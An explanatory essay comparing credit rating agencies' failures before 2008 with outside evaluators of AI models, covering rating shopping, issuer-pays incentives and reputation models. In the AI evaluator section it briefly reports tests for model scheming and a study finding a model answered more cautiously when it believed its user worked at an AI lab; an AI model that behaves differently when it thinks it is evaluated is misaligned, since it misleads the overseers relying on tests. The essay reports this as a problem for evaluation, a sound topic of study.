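# Credit rating agencies and AI model evaluators: where the comparison holds and where it fails

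## What do credit rating agencies and AI evaluators do, and why are they compared?

A credit rating agency is a firm that grades how likely a borrower, or a security the borrower sells, is to repay. Three firms dominate the business: Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. An AI evaluator is an outside body that tests an artificial intelligence developer's models or safety practices and reports on them. The field is only a few years old and has no standard product. People compare the two because both assess risky products that sellers understand far better than the public does, and because the rating agencies failed badly in that role. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, they gave their highest grade to tens of thousands of securities built from home loans, then had to downgrade a large share of them. Critics of private AI testing warn that AI evaluators will fail in the same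 way.

### What a credit rating is

A company or government that wants to borrow from investors sells bonds, which are promises to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. A rating summarises a judgement of how reliable that promise is as a letter grade. The S&P scale runs from AAA ("triple-A", which Moody's writes Aaa) through AA, A, BBB and lower grades to D, for a borrower in default. Bonds rated BBB- or above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk".

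S&P and Fitch base their letter grades on estimates of the probability that a bond defaults. Moody's bases its grades on the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of their money that investors lose in a default. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that the US government set up to investigate the crisis, gives the Moody's benchmark for triple-A as an expected loss over five years of less than 0.0016%, or $16 on a million-dollar bond. For Baa1, a lower grade that is still investment grade, the benchmark is $6,050 on the same bond.

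Investors use ratings because they lack the staff to check every bond themselves, and because the agencies see information that investors do not. American regulators have also used them since 1931. Under a 2001 rule, American banks had to hold five times as much capital (their own money, kept to absorb losses) against a BBB mortgage security as against a triple-A one. Money market funds could buy rated securities only in the top two short-term grades. Private contracts often referred to ratings too, so a downgrade could oblige a borrower to hand over collateral or repay at once. A rating change could therefore move large sums of money even if payments on the bond continued. Since the 1970s, the issuer (the company or bank that sells the debt) has chosen the agency and paid its fee.

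### How pooled mortgages came to carry the top grade

Very few companies have a triple-A rating, and many do not want one, since a business that borrows little and takes few risks may also earn little. In structured finance, a bank can create triple-A bonds by moving a few thousand mortgages into a shell entity, which sells bonds in layers, or tranches, with different claims on the homeowners' payments. The senior tranche is paid first, the next tranche after that, and the bottom one gets whatever remains, so losses reach the bottom tranche first and then move up. In a typical deal, the senior triple-A tranche made up about 80% of the total.

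The law professor Claire Hill explains in *Why Did Rating Agencies Do Such a Bad Job Rating Subprime Securities?* (2010) why this is not inherently deceptive. Suppose the borrowers in the pool owe 100 in total and will not all default together. Some amount below 100 will almost certainly be repaid, even if every loan is poor, but it is hard to estimate how much.

The Commission's staff worked through an example with two bonds, each of which pays $1 or nothing and has a one-half chance of default. An issuer pools them and sells a senior claim to the first dollar that comes in and a junior claim to the second. If the two defaults are independent, the senior claim fails only when both bonds fail, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it is safer than either bond. The junior claim fails with probability 0.75. If the two bonds always fail together, the senior claim fails half the time and is no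 safer than either bond. Between those extremes, the senior claim fails with probability 0.25 × (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two defaults.

With two bonds, a mistaken ρ can at most double the risk, but the possible error grows quickly as the pool gets bigger. With ten such bonds, a claim that fails only if all ten default has about a one in a thousand chance of failing if the defaults are independent, and a one in two chance if they move together. So the grade on the senior tranche depended heavily on how strongly the rater expected mortgages to default together, as they do when house prices fall nationally.

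Banks then pooled the BBB tranches of many mortgage pools into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and sold that in layers too. In the staff's typical example, 76% of the new debt was rated triple-A, although all the tranches behind it were rated BBB.

According to The New York Times, the process was appealing because it turned risky mortgages into investments suitable for people who knew nothing about the underlying loans. No investor could check the income and the house behind each of several hundred mortgages, so investors relied on the triple-A rating instead.

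### The failure of 2007 and 2008

Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated 72,461 tranches of mortgage securities, worth $4.7 trillion. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff, it rated 42,625 of them triple-A, or 90% by value, along with another 2,160 CDO tranches. In 2006 alone it gave 9,029 triple-A ratings to mortgage securities. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* reports that Phil Angelides, the Commission's chairman, called the firm a "Triple-A factory" at a hearing. For comparison, the Commission noted that six private-sector companies in the United States held the same grade.

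US house prices began to fall in 2006 and had dropped 31% by early 2009. One Moody's model, built for prime and near-prime loans, had simulated 1,250 economic scenarios in which prices rose by about 4% a year on average. On 10 July 2007, S&P put 612 subprime tranches on watch for possible downgrade, and Moody's downgraded 399. By the middle of 2009, Moody's had downgraded about 80% of the mortgage tranches it had rated triple-A in 2006. By April 2010, 73% of the 2006 triple-A mortgage securities had been downgraded to junk.

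Downgrades reflect a change of opinion, though, rather than missed payments. By June 2010 just under 10% of the 2006 triple-A mortgage tranches had failed to pay some of the principal they owed, which is still far too many for a grade that was supposed to mean almost no loss. The CDOs did far worse. Moody's had downgraded more than 90% of the 2006 triple-A CDO tranches by the end of 2008, and over 80% of them eventually failed to repay in full. The ratings were least accurate for this second round of pooling, which depended most on the guess about correlation.

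How much blame the agencies deserve is disputed. The Commission concluded that they were "key enablers of the financial meltdown", because nobody could have sold the securities without their approval. In response to similar criticism, S&P said that it, like many others, had failed to foresee the speed and extent of the housing downturn, HousingWire reported. Hill partly accepts this defence, since some very sophisticated money managers missed the same thing, but she thinks the agencies' models left out readily available knowledge. One analyst recalled rating a $1 billion deal in 90 minutes.

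### What AI evaluators produce

There is no letter scale for AI models. There is also no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026. The organisations that evaluate models are roughly of three kinds: nonprofits, government institutes and commercial firms.

The best-known of the nonprofits is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. METR says it has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain such behavior. It publishes research, evaluations and incident investigations. Apollo Research, a London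 group that began as a nonprofit, tests whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds methods for examining models.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a British government department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US standards agency, NIST. Both test models for dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack, and share some findings with officials and developers but not with the public. Among private companies, Faculty, a British AI company now owned by the consultancy Accenture, sells safety testing, and Vals AI scores models on tasks from law, finance and other professions. Vals comes closest to a rating agency in form because it puts many models on one scale, but its scores mostly measure how well a model does a job rather than how safe it is.

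A finding that Transluce published in August 2026 is fairly typical of what AI evaluators produce. Transluce kept a set of tasks the same and changed only who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the supposed user worked at an AI lab, the model's answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer and more critical. This helps readers judge how far to trust tests run by lab staff. The study gives no pass or fail grade, and it would be hard to say what a pass would mean. It also points to a problem that credit analysts did not have in this form. A pool of mortgages cannot change its behaviour for the analyst, although the bank that assembles the pool can adjust it until it gets the grade it wants.

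Some evaluators have said they do not fill the role that the comparison gives them. After METR ran early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, some outsiders took it for an auditor, and it published a correction: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a decision to release. METR's access was also too limited for an audit. Its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to see what it might be capable of), and they never had the final version that OpenAI released.

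Rating agencies also sometimes worked with incomplete data. Hill describes an analyst who in 2001 asked for the loan-by-loan data behind a CDO named Pinstripe. A managing director called the request totally unreasonable and told him to devise some method of producing a credit estimate anyway. The agency had to deliver a grade, and investors could not tell from the grade whether the analyst had seen the loan data. METR did not have to deliver a grade, so it could say that it had not seen enough.

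*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for changing this. It calls for outside experts with deep access to non-public information to verify the safety claims of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Several of its co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the model, so a high-level audit could still reach a damning verdict. At higher levels the auditor relies less on the company's word, and at the top level the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1 and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They also warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A credit rating,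 by contrast, concerns a fixed promise to repay, and the agency reviews the rating as payments come in.

Banks and funds also had to care about triple-A ratings because rules on what they could hold referred to them. No comparable set of rules yet depends on an AI evaluator's opinion. The nearest equivalent is the policies many developers have adopted, based on an idea METR prototyped, under which a model's measured capabilities determine how strong the safeguards must be. The company that supplies the model also decides which capability levels require stronger safeguards.

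### Freedman's licensed verifiers and Scholl's reply

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, wants to build independent oversight of AI developers because he thinks they cannot be relied on to evaluate themselves. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), writing after hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that summer, observe that the public learned of the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found them otherwise.

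His remedy is the independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to check AI developers against set standards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in, gaining a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* counts California's SB 813 as the first comprehensive law of this kind in the United States. The appeal is that elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable and experts establish the facts, which would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

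Those last phrases are Freedman's, as quoted by his critic Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, in the online publication Transformer. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), Scholl doubts that facts can be insulated in this way at all, noting that vaccines are safe but have still been drawn into politics. His main objection, though, is about incentives, and he bases it on the example of the rating agencies.

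The banks that assembled mortgage pools paid the rating agencies to grade those pools, and an AI developer would likewise be the client of the organisation that verifies it. The agencies also competed for business, so if an analyst thought that a pool did not deserve triple-A, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency, a practice known as rating shopping. Verifiers would face the same pressure, and Scholl expects them to do the minimum the government's standard allows and compete on speed and cost.

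He thinks penalties would not correct this because they come late and are small. An agency that refused the work lost market share at once, while punishment for bad ratings came a decade or so later and never threatened the firm's survival. He also cites the fine of just $745,000 for the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Customers would not correct it either. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspector, but some buyers of AI might see a lax verifier as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features, since much of the harm would fall on other people. He thinks AI may be the worse case here because the banks at least knew the stakes.

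Scholl also considers the obvious fix of assigning verifiers at random so that developers cannot choose them. He objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. That would weaken Fathom's plan as designed, though a government could decide that independence mattered more.

Brundage and colleagues, who support private auditing, call for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They note that developers can already shape the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Developers can also decide which evaluators get access, so they have influence even when there is no grade to shop for.

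Scholl says that the government certified the rating agencies just as it would license verifiers, but on paper licensing would give it more control. The US securities regulator did recognise certain agencies from 1975, but it mainly considered whether the market accepted their ratings as credible, and a 2006 law expressly barred it from regulating the substance of ratings. Under Freedman's plan, a verifier could lose its licence if the required outcomes were not met, although withdrawing a licence after a catastrophe would also be a late penalty.

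The other difficulty is that the agencies may have believed their own ratings. In Scholl's story, someone at the agency doubts the grade but is overruled for commercial reasons. Hill thinks this cannot be the whole explanation, because issuers also paid for corporate bond ratings and very few of those were triple-A. She argues that the fee gave the agencies a "can do" attitude, and that they then sincerely convinced themselves the structures worked. If she is right, taking the fee away would remove one source of error, but an evaluator with no client to please could still trust a method that fails on the case that matters.

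Where motive is the problem, Scholl's argument comes down to a sum. Suppose an evaluator doubts a product. Refusing to pass it costs F, the value of the business that the client takes elsewhere. A false pass, a favourable result for something that is in fact dangerous, costs L in lost income and standing, but only if the error comes to light, with probability p, and only after t years. With a discount rate of r, leniency pays when

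F > p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t

As a hypothetical example, a 50% chance of losing 100 in ten years, discounted at 10% a year, is equivalent to losing about 19 today. A client worth more than 19 is therefore worth keeping despite the risk. Whether AI evaluators face the same trade-off as the rating agencies did depends on five things.

- **Who pays.** A fee from the developer makes F large. Donations or public money may shrink it, unless the evaluator depends on the developer for something else, such as access to unreleased models.
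- **Whether nonprofit status helps.** An organisation without shareholders may care less about F, but it still has salaries to pay and a position to protect.
- **How few the clients are.** Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the loss of one could cost an evaluator much of its work.
- **Whether errors can be seen, and how soon.** This sets p and t. A bond that misses a payment does so in front of its investors, while a dangerous ability that a tester overlooked may go unnoticed for years.
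- **Who is left to punish the evaluator after a disaster.** L is only as large as the clients, courts, funders and governments that remain able and willing to impose it.

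## When does the fear of losing its reputation keep a rater honest?

When critics accused the rating agencies of being knowingly lax with mortgage securities, the agencies replied that laxity would have put their reputation at too much risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, built an economic model to test this defence. It assumes that a rater that expects to be in business for years will give up a gain now to protect its later income. Scholl doubts that AI verifiers would have enough at stake for this to work, and economists have worked out in some detail when it does.

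### Why a seller needs something to lose

The basic argument comes from a paper about ordinary goods, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981). The paper considers a product whose quality buyers cannot check before they pay, and a promise that no court will enforce, such as how a hamburger will taste. A cheated buyer can only stop buying. Klein and Leffler make this sanction as strong as possible by assuming that buyers know which firm made what they bought and can tell one another at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them for good in the next period. They also assume that managers care only about wealth and "place no value on honesty per se".

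Even under these conditions, the threat of losing customers doesn't keep firms honest in an ordinary competitive market. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the good product, so an honest firm earns no more than it could elsewhere and loses nothing when its customers leave. Cheating earns one period of extra profit, so every firm cheats. Buyers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality they can verify.

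A firm can stay honest if its price stays above the costs it could recover by leaving the business. It then earns a premium on its sales, and it keeps its promise as long as the discounted value of all future premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay. A premium of 5 a year forever is worth 100 today at an interest rate of 5%, but only 50 at 10%, so a less patient firm needs a larger premium to offset the same gain from cheating.

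They note that cheating becomes more profitable, and the premium has to rise, if buyers communicate badly or forget, or if uninformed new buyers keep arriving. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium is large enough to keep it honest. Buyers will expect it to cheat in its last period and refuse to pay for quality then. The firm therefore has no reason to protect its reputation in the period before, so it will cheat then too, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the closing date is enough to prevent this. They also expect the mechanism to fail for goods that a cheat can produce in bulk at almost no cost, such as money, which governments usually supply. A triple-A grade resembles money in that it costs an agency no more to issue than a lower grade.

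Credit ratings also differ from ordinary products in who gets cheated. An issuer that buys an inflated rating gets what it wanted, while the investors who are misled are not the agency's customers. They can punish the agency only indirectly, by ignoring its ratings until those ratings no longer lower borrowing costs and issuers see no reason to pay for them. Rules that tell banks and funds to use ratings weaken this threat, because an investor who distrusts a rating may still need it. Where no such rules apply, an AI evaluator's favourable report helps a developer only as far as outsiders believe it.

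### Why a boom weakens the threat

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, apply the argument to an agency that the issuer pays. In their model an investment is good or bad with equal probability. A good one never defaults, and a bad one sometimes does. The agency posts a fee, analyses the investment and gets a private signal of its quality, which is right more often than not. It then offers the issuer a good or a bad rating, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. No issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one.

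Some of the investors are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, while others are trusting and take the rating at face value. The trusting ones might be, for example, pension fund managers whose pay depends very little on how their investments turn out.

At the time of sale, investors cannot tell whether the published rating matches the agency's private signal. If the investment later defaults, they find out whether the agency lied, and they ignore a liar's ratings from then on. An agency that passed on a good signal and was unlucky keeps its business. If the investment does not default, investors never learn about a lie. Bolton and colleagues admit that it is somewhat extreme to assume a default reveals whether the agency lied, since in practice a lie is hard to prove even afterwards.

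The agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee is larger than the expected loss from damage to its reputation. That loss is the chance that an investment it privately thinks is bad will default, multiplied by the future profits it would forfeit. Suppose the agency's private signal is right 80% of the time and bad investments default half the time. The chance of default is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so an agency with future profits of 100 at stake will lie for any fee above 40.

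In a boom, more investors trust ratings, and issuers will pay more for an inflated one because these investors overpay for the security. Defaults are also rarer, so the inflated rating is less likely to be exposed. A more accurate credit model raises the fee by making a good rating more valuable to trusting investors, but it also makes it more likely that a security the agency judged to be bad will fail. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* similarly treats the value of a reputation as varying with fee income, default rates, expectations about the future and competition for analysts.

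So far the future profits have been a fixed number, but Bolton and colleagues also let the model determine them, using two periods. In the second period the agency has no future to protect, so it inflates its ratings and earns some profit X. X is all it can lose by lying in the first period. If w is the weight of future business relative to present business, and the chance of exposure is still 0.4, lying in the first period is profitable when X > 0.4 × w × X, or w < 2.5. The agency is honest only if it expects the second period to matter at least two and a half times as much as the first. That might be true at the start of a boom, but it is unlikely near the end of one. Klein and Leffler's buyers would expect cheating in the last period, which would remove the agency's reason to be honest earlier. Here the trusting investors keep paying, and without them the agency would have no future profit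 to protect.

### Income from other business

Mathis and colleagues model a single agency whose reputation develops over time. They find that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is too lax, and when its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate its ratings. Bolton and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the paper, describe a cycle in which the agency rates accurately to build trust and then uses that trust to collect fees for inflated ratings.

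The agency with the best reputation is the most dangerous, even though it has the most to lose. Investors will believe its inflated ratings as readily as its honest ones, so it can gain the most by selling them, and another year of accurate work can hardly improve a reputation that is already excellent.

Their evidence is that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated triple-A by the three main agencies rose over eight years, other things being equal. Their model predicts this, but honest agencies whose own models were too optimistic about house prices might have produced the same trend. Bolton and colleagues also object that the model covers only a monopoly.

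Income from other business helps keep an agency honest because it adds to what the agency could lose by lying without adding to what it gains. An agency that inflates a mortgage rating earns no extra fees from corporate bonds, but it could lose the corporate bond business it has. Klein and Leffler make the same point about a firm with many products, provided that a buyer who is cheated on one product stops buying the others too. Investors in ratings may not do this. Coffee (2011) writes in *Ratings Reform* that the agencies failed largely in structured finance and that corporate bond ratings did not have similar problems. Investors therefore had some reason to keep trusting the corporate ratings, and if they did, that income was never really at risk.

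The same doubt applies to a consultancy that tests AI models as a sideline. Most of its income comes from other work, but clients who hire it to redesign a payroll system may not care that it once misjudged a model. A nonprofit that only tests frontier models has no other business to protect, but it depends almost entirely on people believing its tests.

Competition does not necessarily make raters more honest either. In Bolton and colleagues' model with two agencies, a second good rating adds less for investors than the first, so each agency can charge less for inflating, but each also has less future business to lose. In the two-period version, the condition for honesty is the same with one agency as with two. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017), a survey of the research, describes a similar tension. Rivals make an agency worry about losing market share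 to a competitor with a better reputation, but they also drive down the fees that make a good reputation worth having. The licensed verifiers in Freedman's plan would compete as well, and if competition drove their fees down to cost, they would be like Klein and Leffler's firms with nothing to lose.

Some economists are more optimistic. In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments in equilibrium, though some distortion remains because issuers can buy ratings without revealing them. Cole and Cooley consider much of the regulatory concern about issuers paying for ratings "a distraction". It is not clear from the data which view is right. Sangiorgi and Spatt call the evidence that reputation has an impact "surprisingly limited", given how badly the major agencies did on securitisations.

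### One inequality

The conditions in these papers can be put roughly into one line. The inequality below is a simplification made for this reference, and none of the papers uses it in this form. A rater stays honest if

g ≤ m × q × d × s × V

where

- g is the gain from a false pass, such as a fee, repeat business or continued access;
- V is the value of the future income or standing that rests on trust in the rater;
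- q is the chance that the error shows and that people trace it to the rater;
- d is the discount for delay, a number that falls further below 1 the longer the error takes to show;
- s is the share of V that the rater then loses;
- m is the chance that those able to punish the rater are still there to do it.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. It differs from the sum that summarised Scholl's argument by splitting the loss L into s and V and adding m. Klein and Leffler's market is the special case in which q, s and m all equal 1, so only the delay and the size of the premium matter. Bolton and colleagues also set s and m to 1 but let q depend on how often bad investments default. Mathis and colleagues' condition on other income is about the size of V relative to g.

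A rater with a very valuable reputation may still face a small penalty because the terms multiply. If q, d, s and m are each 0.5, the rater expects to lose only about 6% of V.

The numbers in the following cases are invented to show how the inequality works, and they are not estimates of anything.

| Case | g | V | q | d | s | m | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate bond | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 24 | Honest |
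| Boom in mortgage securities | 20 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 8.4 | Inflates |
| Unpaid AI evaluator | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.6 | False pass pays |
| Unpaid AI evaluator, punishers mostly gone | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | False pass pays |

An agency gains little from inflating a corporate bond's rating because no single borrower provides much of its revenue. Coffee notes that when corporate bonds were the agencies' main business, no client accounted for more than 1% of it. A company's default is also public, and investors can look up who rated its bonds. In this example, the penalty is 24 times the gain.

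In the mortgage boom, the agency has the same reputation to protect, but an investment bank brings it one large deal after another, so g is 20. Rising house prices hide bad loans for longer, which lowers q and d. The share lost is also smaller, because all the agencies make the same mistake and investors have no obviously better one to choose. The penalty falls to 8.4, which is less than the gain, so the agency inflates its ratings. Neither change would be enough alone, since the agency would stay honest if the penalty were still the corporate bond's 24, or if the gain were only 1.

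The table treats each rating as a separate decision, which understates the incentive to inflate, because an agency can profit from many inflated ratings but lose its reputation only once. Suppose it inflated the ratings of 50 corporate bonds for a total gain of 50, and that this made discovery certain. The penalty would rise only to 0.8 × 0.3 × 200 = 48, leaving the agency with a net gain of 2. Klein and Leffler's cheating firm similarly expands output as far as it profitably can before its customers leave.

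The AI evaluator receives no fee but still wants access to unreleased models, so it can gain by keeping the developer happy. Trust is nearly all it has, so s is high, but q is low because a missed danger may never come to light. The evaluator still has more reason to be honest than the agency in the boom. Each would gain 10% of V by being dishonest, but the evaluator expects to lose 7.2% of V and the agency only 4.2%. Dishonesty therefore pays for the evaluator too, but this result is fragile, since honesty would pay if q were 0.14 instead of 0.1. The example shows that taking away the fee does not guarantee that a selfish evaluator would be honest, but it does not suggest that unpaid evaluators give false passes.

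If m falls to 0.2, q would have to be about 0.7 to restore honesty. An m that low makes sense only for a catastrophe, after which funders, courts or governments might no longer exist or might have more urgent problems than punishing an evaluator. After an ordinary failure, m would be close to 1. An evaluator's fear of losing its reputation is therefore weakest for the errors that matter most, unless it expects people to catch them before any disaster.

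### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality describes a rater deciding whether to give a pass it knows is false. It does not apply directly to a rater who believes its own grade, as Hill thinks the agencies did, though fear of losing its reputation might still make such a rater check its methods more carefully. But outsiders who cannot tell a lie from a mistake will punish some honest raters for bad luck, and a dishonest rater can blame bad luck too.

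Removing the temptation to lie does not prevent careless work. Bolton and colleagues consider making issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating turns out to be. The agency then has no reason to inflate its ratings, but it also has no reason to spend money on accuracy. If nobody can hold it to a standard, it would do the minimum, and its ratings would be no better than a coin toss. Issuers would foresee this and not hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend oversight of the agencies' methods along with upfront fees. The inequality can cover this case if g stands for the money a rater saves by skimping on the work.

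Klein and Leffler assume away pride in the work, which would add a term to the right-hand side. A tester who is ashamed of signing a false report feels that shame immediately, whether or not anyone finds out, so neither the chance of detection nor the delay reduces the effect. In the example of the unpaid evaluator, shame worth 1.4 would close the gap between 3.6 and 5, but if m is 0.2, it would have to be worth about 4.3. A mission to prevent disasters can work in the same way, but it can also raise g, because someone who believes that testers inside a company make the world safer has an unselfish reason not to annoy the company.

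A rater may also be tempted to be too harsh. An evaluator whose donors fear AI could gain attention and money from a false alarm, meaning an unfavourable result for a safe model. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that agencies have reasons to seem tough to investors and lenient to issuers. Agencies sometimes publish unsolicited ratings, which issuers have not paid for, and these tend to be lower than paid ones. In the early 2000s securities regulators discouraged unsolicited ratings, suspecting that agencies were using low grades to extort fees. The gap may instead arise because issuers tend to buy ratings when they expect good ones. Regulators later encouraged unsolicited ratings as a check on paid ones.

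The inequality also applies to false alarms, with different values. The developer has the motive and the data to contest an unfair result, which raises q. But if the developer responds by holding the model back, nobody finds out whether the model would have caused harm.

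## Who pays the rater, and does the payment bend the result?

For most of their history, rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. John Moody began in 1909 with a manual of railway bond ratings. Moody's and Fitch started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. The economist Lawrence White writes in *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) that nobody has definitively established why they switched, but he suggests several possible reasons. Photocopiers let subscribers share the ratings with people who hadn't paid. The railway company Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970, which shocked the bond market and may have made issuers more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure investors. The agencies may also have realised, belatedly, that regulations on what banks could hold meant issuers needed ratings.

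In structured finance, an agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating and the deal closed. Rating shopping therefore cost a bank very little, since the agencies it turned down got little or nothing for their preliminary reviews. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, persuaded the three big agencies to charge banks for the preliminary review whether or not the bank hired them.

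Charging the same fee whatever the result removes only part of the pressure on a rater, which can still have a strong motive to give a false pass. Suppose a rater earns 10 for one job, expects 50 from the same client in later years, and sells it other services worth 100. If the client pays only for a favourable result, the rater loses the 10 by giving an unfavourable one. If the client pays regardless, the rater keeps the 10, but the client may still be less likely to come back. If an unfavourable result lowers the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points and the chance of keeping the other work by 5 points, the rater expects to lose 0.2 × 50 + 0.05 × 100 = 15, which is more than the fee.

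### What happened to ratings when issuers began to pay

Between 1970 and 1974, issuers paid Moody's for corporate bond ratings while investors still paid S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, tested the effect of the fee by comparing the two agencies' grades for the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. While investors paid S&P, its grades were lower than Moody's. After the switch, S&P's grades rose and the difference disappeared.

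The comparison with Moody's makes the test convincing. A recession would have changed both agencies' opinion of a borrower, so it would not have closed the gap between them. S&P might still have relaxed its standards in 1974 for a reason unrelated to fees, so Jiang and colleagues also looked at which bonds got the higher grades. S&P raised its grades only where its conflict of interest was greater, meaning it could expect a larger fee or the borrower's credit was weaker. A general change of method should have affected the other bonds too.

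The study compares two sets of opinions, so S&P's ratings could have been too harsh when investors were paying. But it is hard to see why they would have been too harsh mainly for the bonds that later earned S&P the most money.

Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* For each one, they compared the largest triple-A tranche that a leading agency's model supported with the triple-A tranche the agency approved. The agency often approved a larger tranche than its model supported, and the additions grew over time.

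Having more debt rated triple-A was valuable to the bank. In a hypothetical $1 billion CDO, the model supports $650 million of triple-A debt, but the agency approves $770 million. If triple-A investors accept an interest rate 1.5 percentage points lower than investors in the next tranche, the bank saves $1.8 million a year on the additional $120 million.

Griffin and Tang found little evidence that the additions reflected things analysts knew and the model left out. The obvious explanations did not account for the additions well, and the CDOs for which the model allowed the least triple-A debt received the largest ones. CDOs with larger additions were also downgraded more severely later. The agency was lenient in applying its default standard too. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the triple-A CDOs met only the default standard it had set for AA. After accounting for both kinds of leniency, Griffin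 and Tang found that the average triple-A tranche had only the protection against losses required for a BBB grade.

This is weaker evidence about payment than the S&P study, because issuers paid for every rating in the sample and there was no other payer to compare them with. It does show how an agency could be lenient without changing its official model.

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, one of the few agencies that investors still pay. It finds that Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to warn of a default. The difference is not necessarily a result of who pays, because a fund that has to sell any bond that falls below investment grade may also prefer ratings that seldom change.

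Strobl and Xia (2012), in *The Issuer-Pays Rating Model and Ratings Inflation*, answer that objection better. They compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors. S&P was more generous, relative to Egan-Jones, to firms whose business it had more reason to want. These included firms with more short-term debt, which have to borrow again soon, and firms that had given S&P a smaller share of their past bond issues. A preference for stable ratings would not explain that pattern.

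The effect of competition also seems to depend on who pays the rater. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of a firm responded more to credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, started covering it. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, which issuers pay. As Fitch's market share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default.

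### The case for letting issuers pay

Defenders of the issuer-pays model generally admit that it creates a conflict of interest, but they point out that investors have conflicts too. A fund loses money when an agency downgrades a bond it owns, and a trader who has bet against the bond gains. Before the crisis, many investors wanted the triple-A label almost as much as the banks did, because it let them earn a little more interest on an asset that regulators treated as very safe. An agency that depended on those investors' subscriptions would also have had reasons to rate generously.

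When issuers pay, an agency can also publish its ratings free. Under a subscription model, small investors would see the ratings late or not at all, and outsiders would find it harder to check an agency's record. Subscribers can leak a letter grade in seconds, so an agency may struggle to earn enough from them to pay for good analysts. Photocopiers already posed this problem in 1970, and it has become worse since.

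Hill's objection that issuers also paid for corporate ratings is harder to answer. If the fee alone ruined ratings, the corporate ratings the same agencies had sold for more than thirty years should have failed too.

The studies of corporate bonds do not contradict her, because a small bias can be harmless in one market and disastrous in another. S&P's corporate grades rose when issuers began to pay, but only to the level of Moody's, and corporate ratings remained useful for decades. A bank can rearrange a pool of assets until it just qualifies for a grade, but a manufacturer cannot rebuild itself that way. Banks would therefore exploit even slight generosity in every structured finance deal, and a few banks brought the agencies thousands of deals.

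The fee, then, seems to determine the direction of a rater's errors, while their size depends on how much room the rater has for judgement and how much any one client is worth to it. AI evaluators have a lot of room for judgement, because nobody has settled what a rigorous test must cover, and they have very few potential clients. If developers paid them, the conditions would be closer to those of structured finance than to those of corporate bonds.

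### Who pays the AI evaluators

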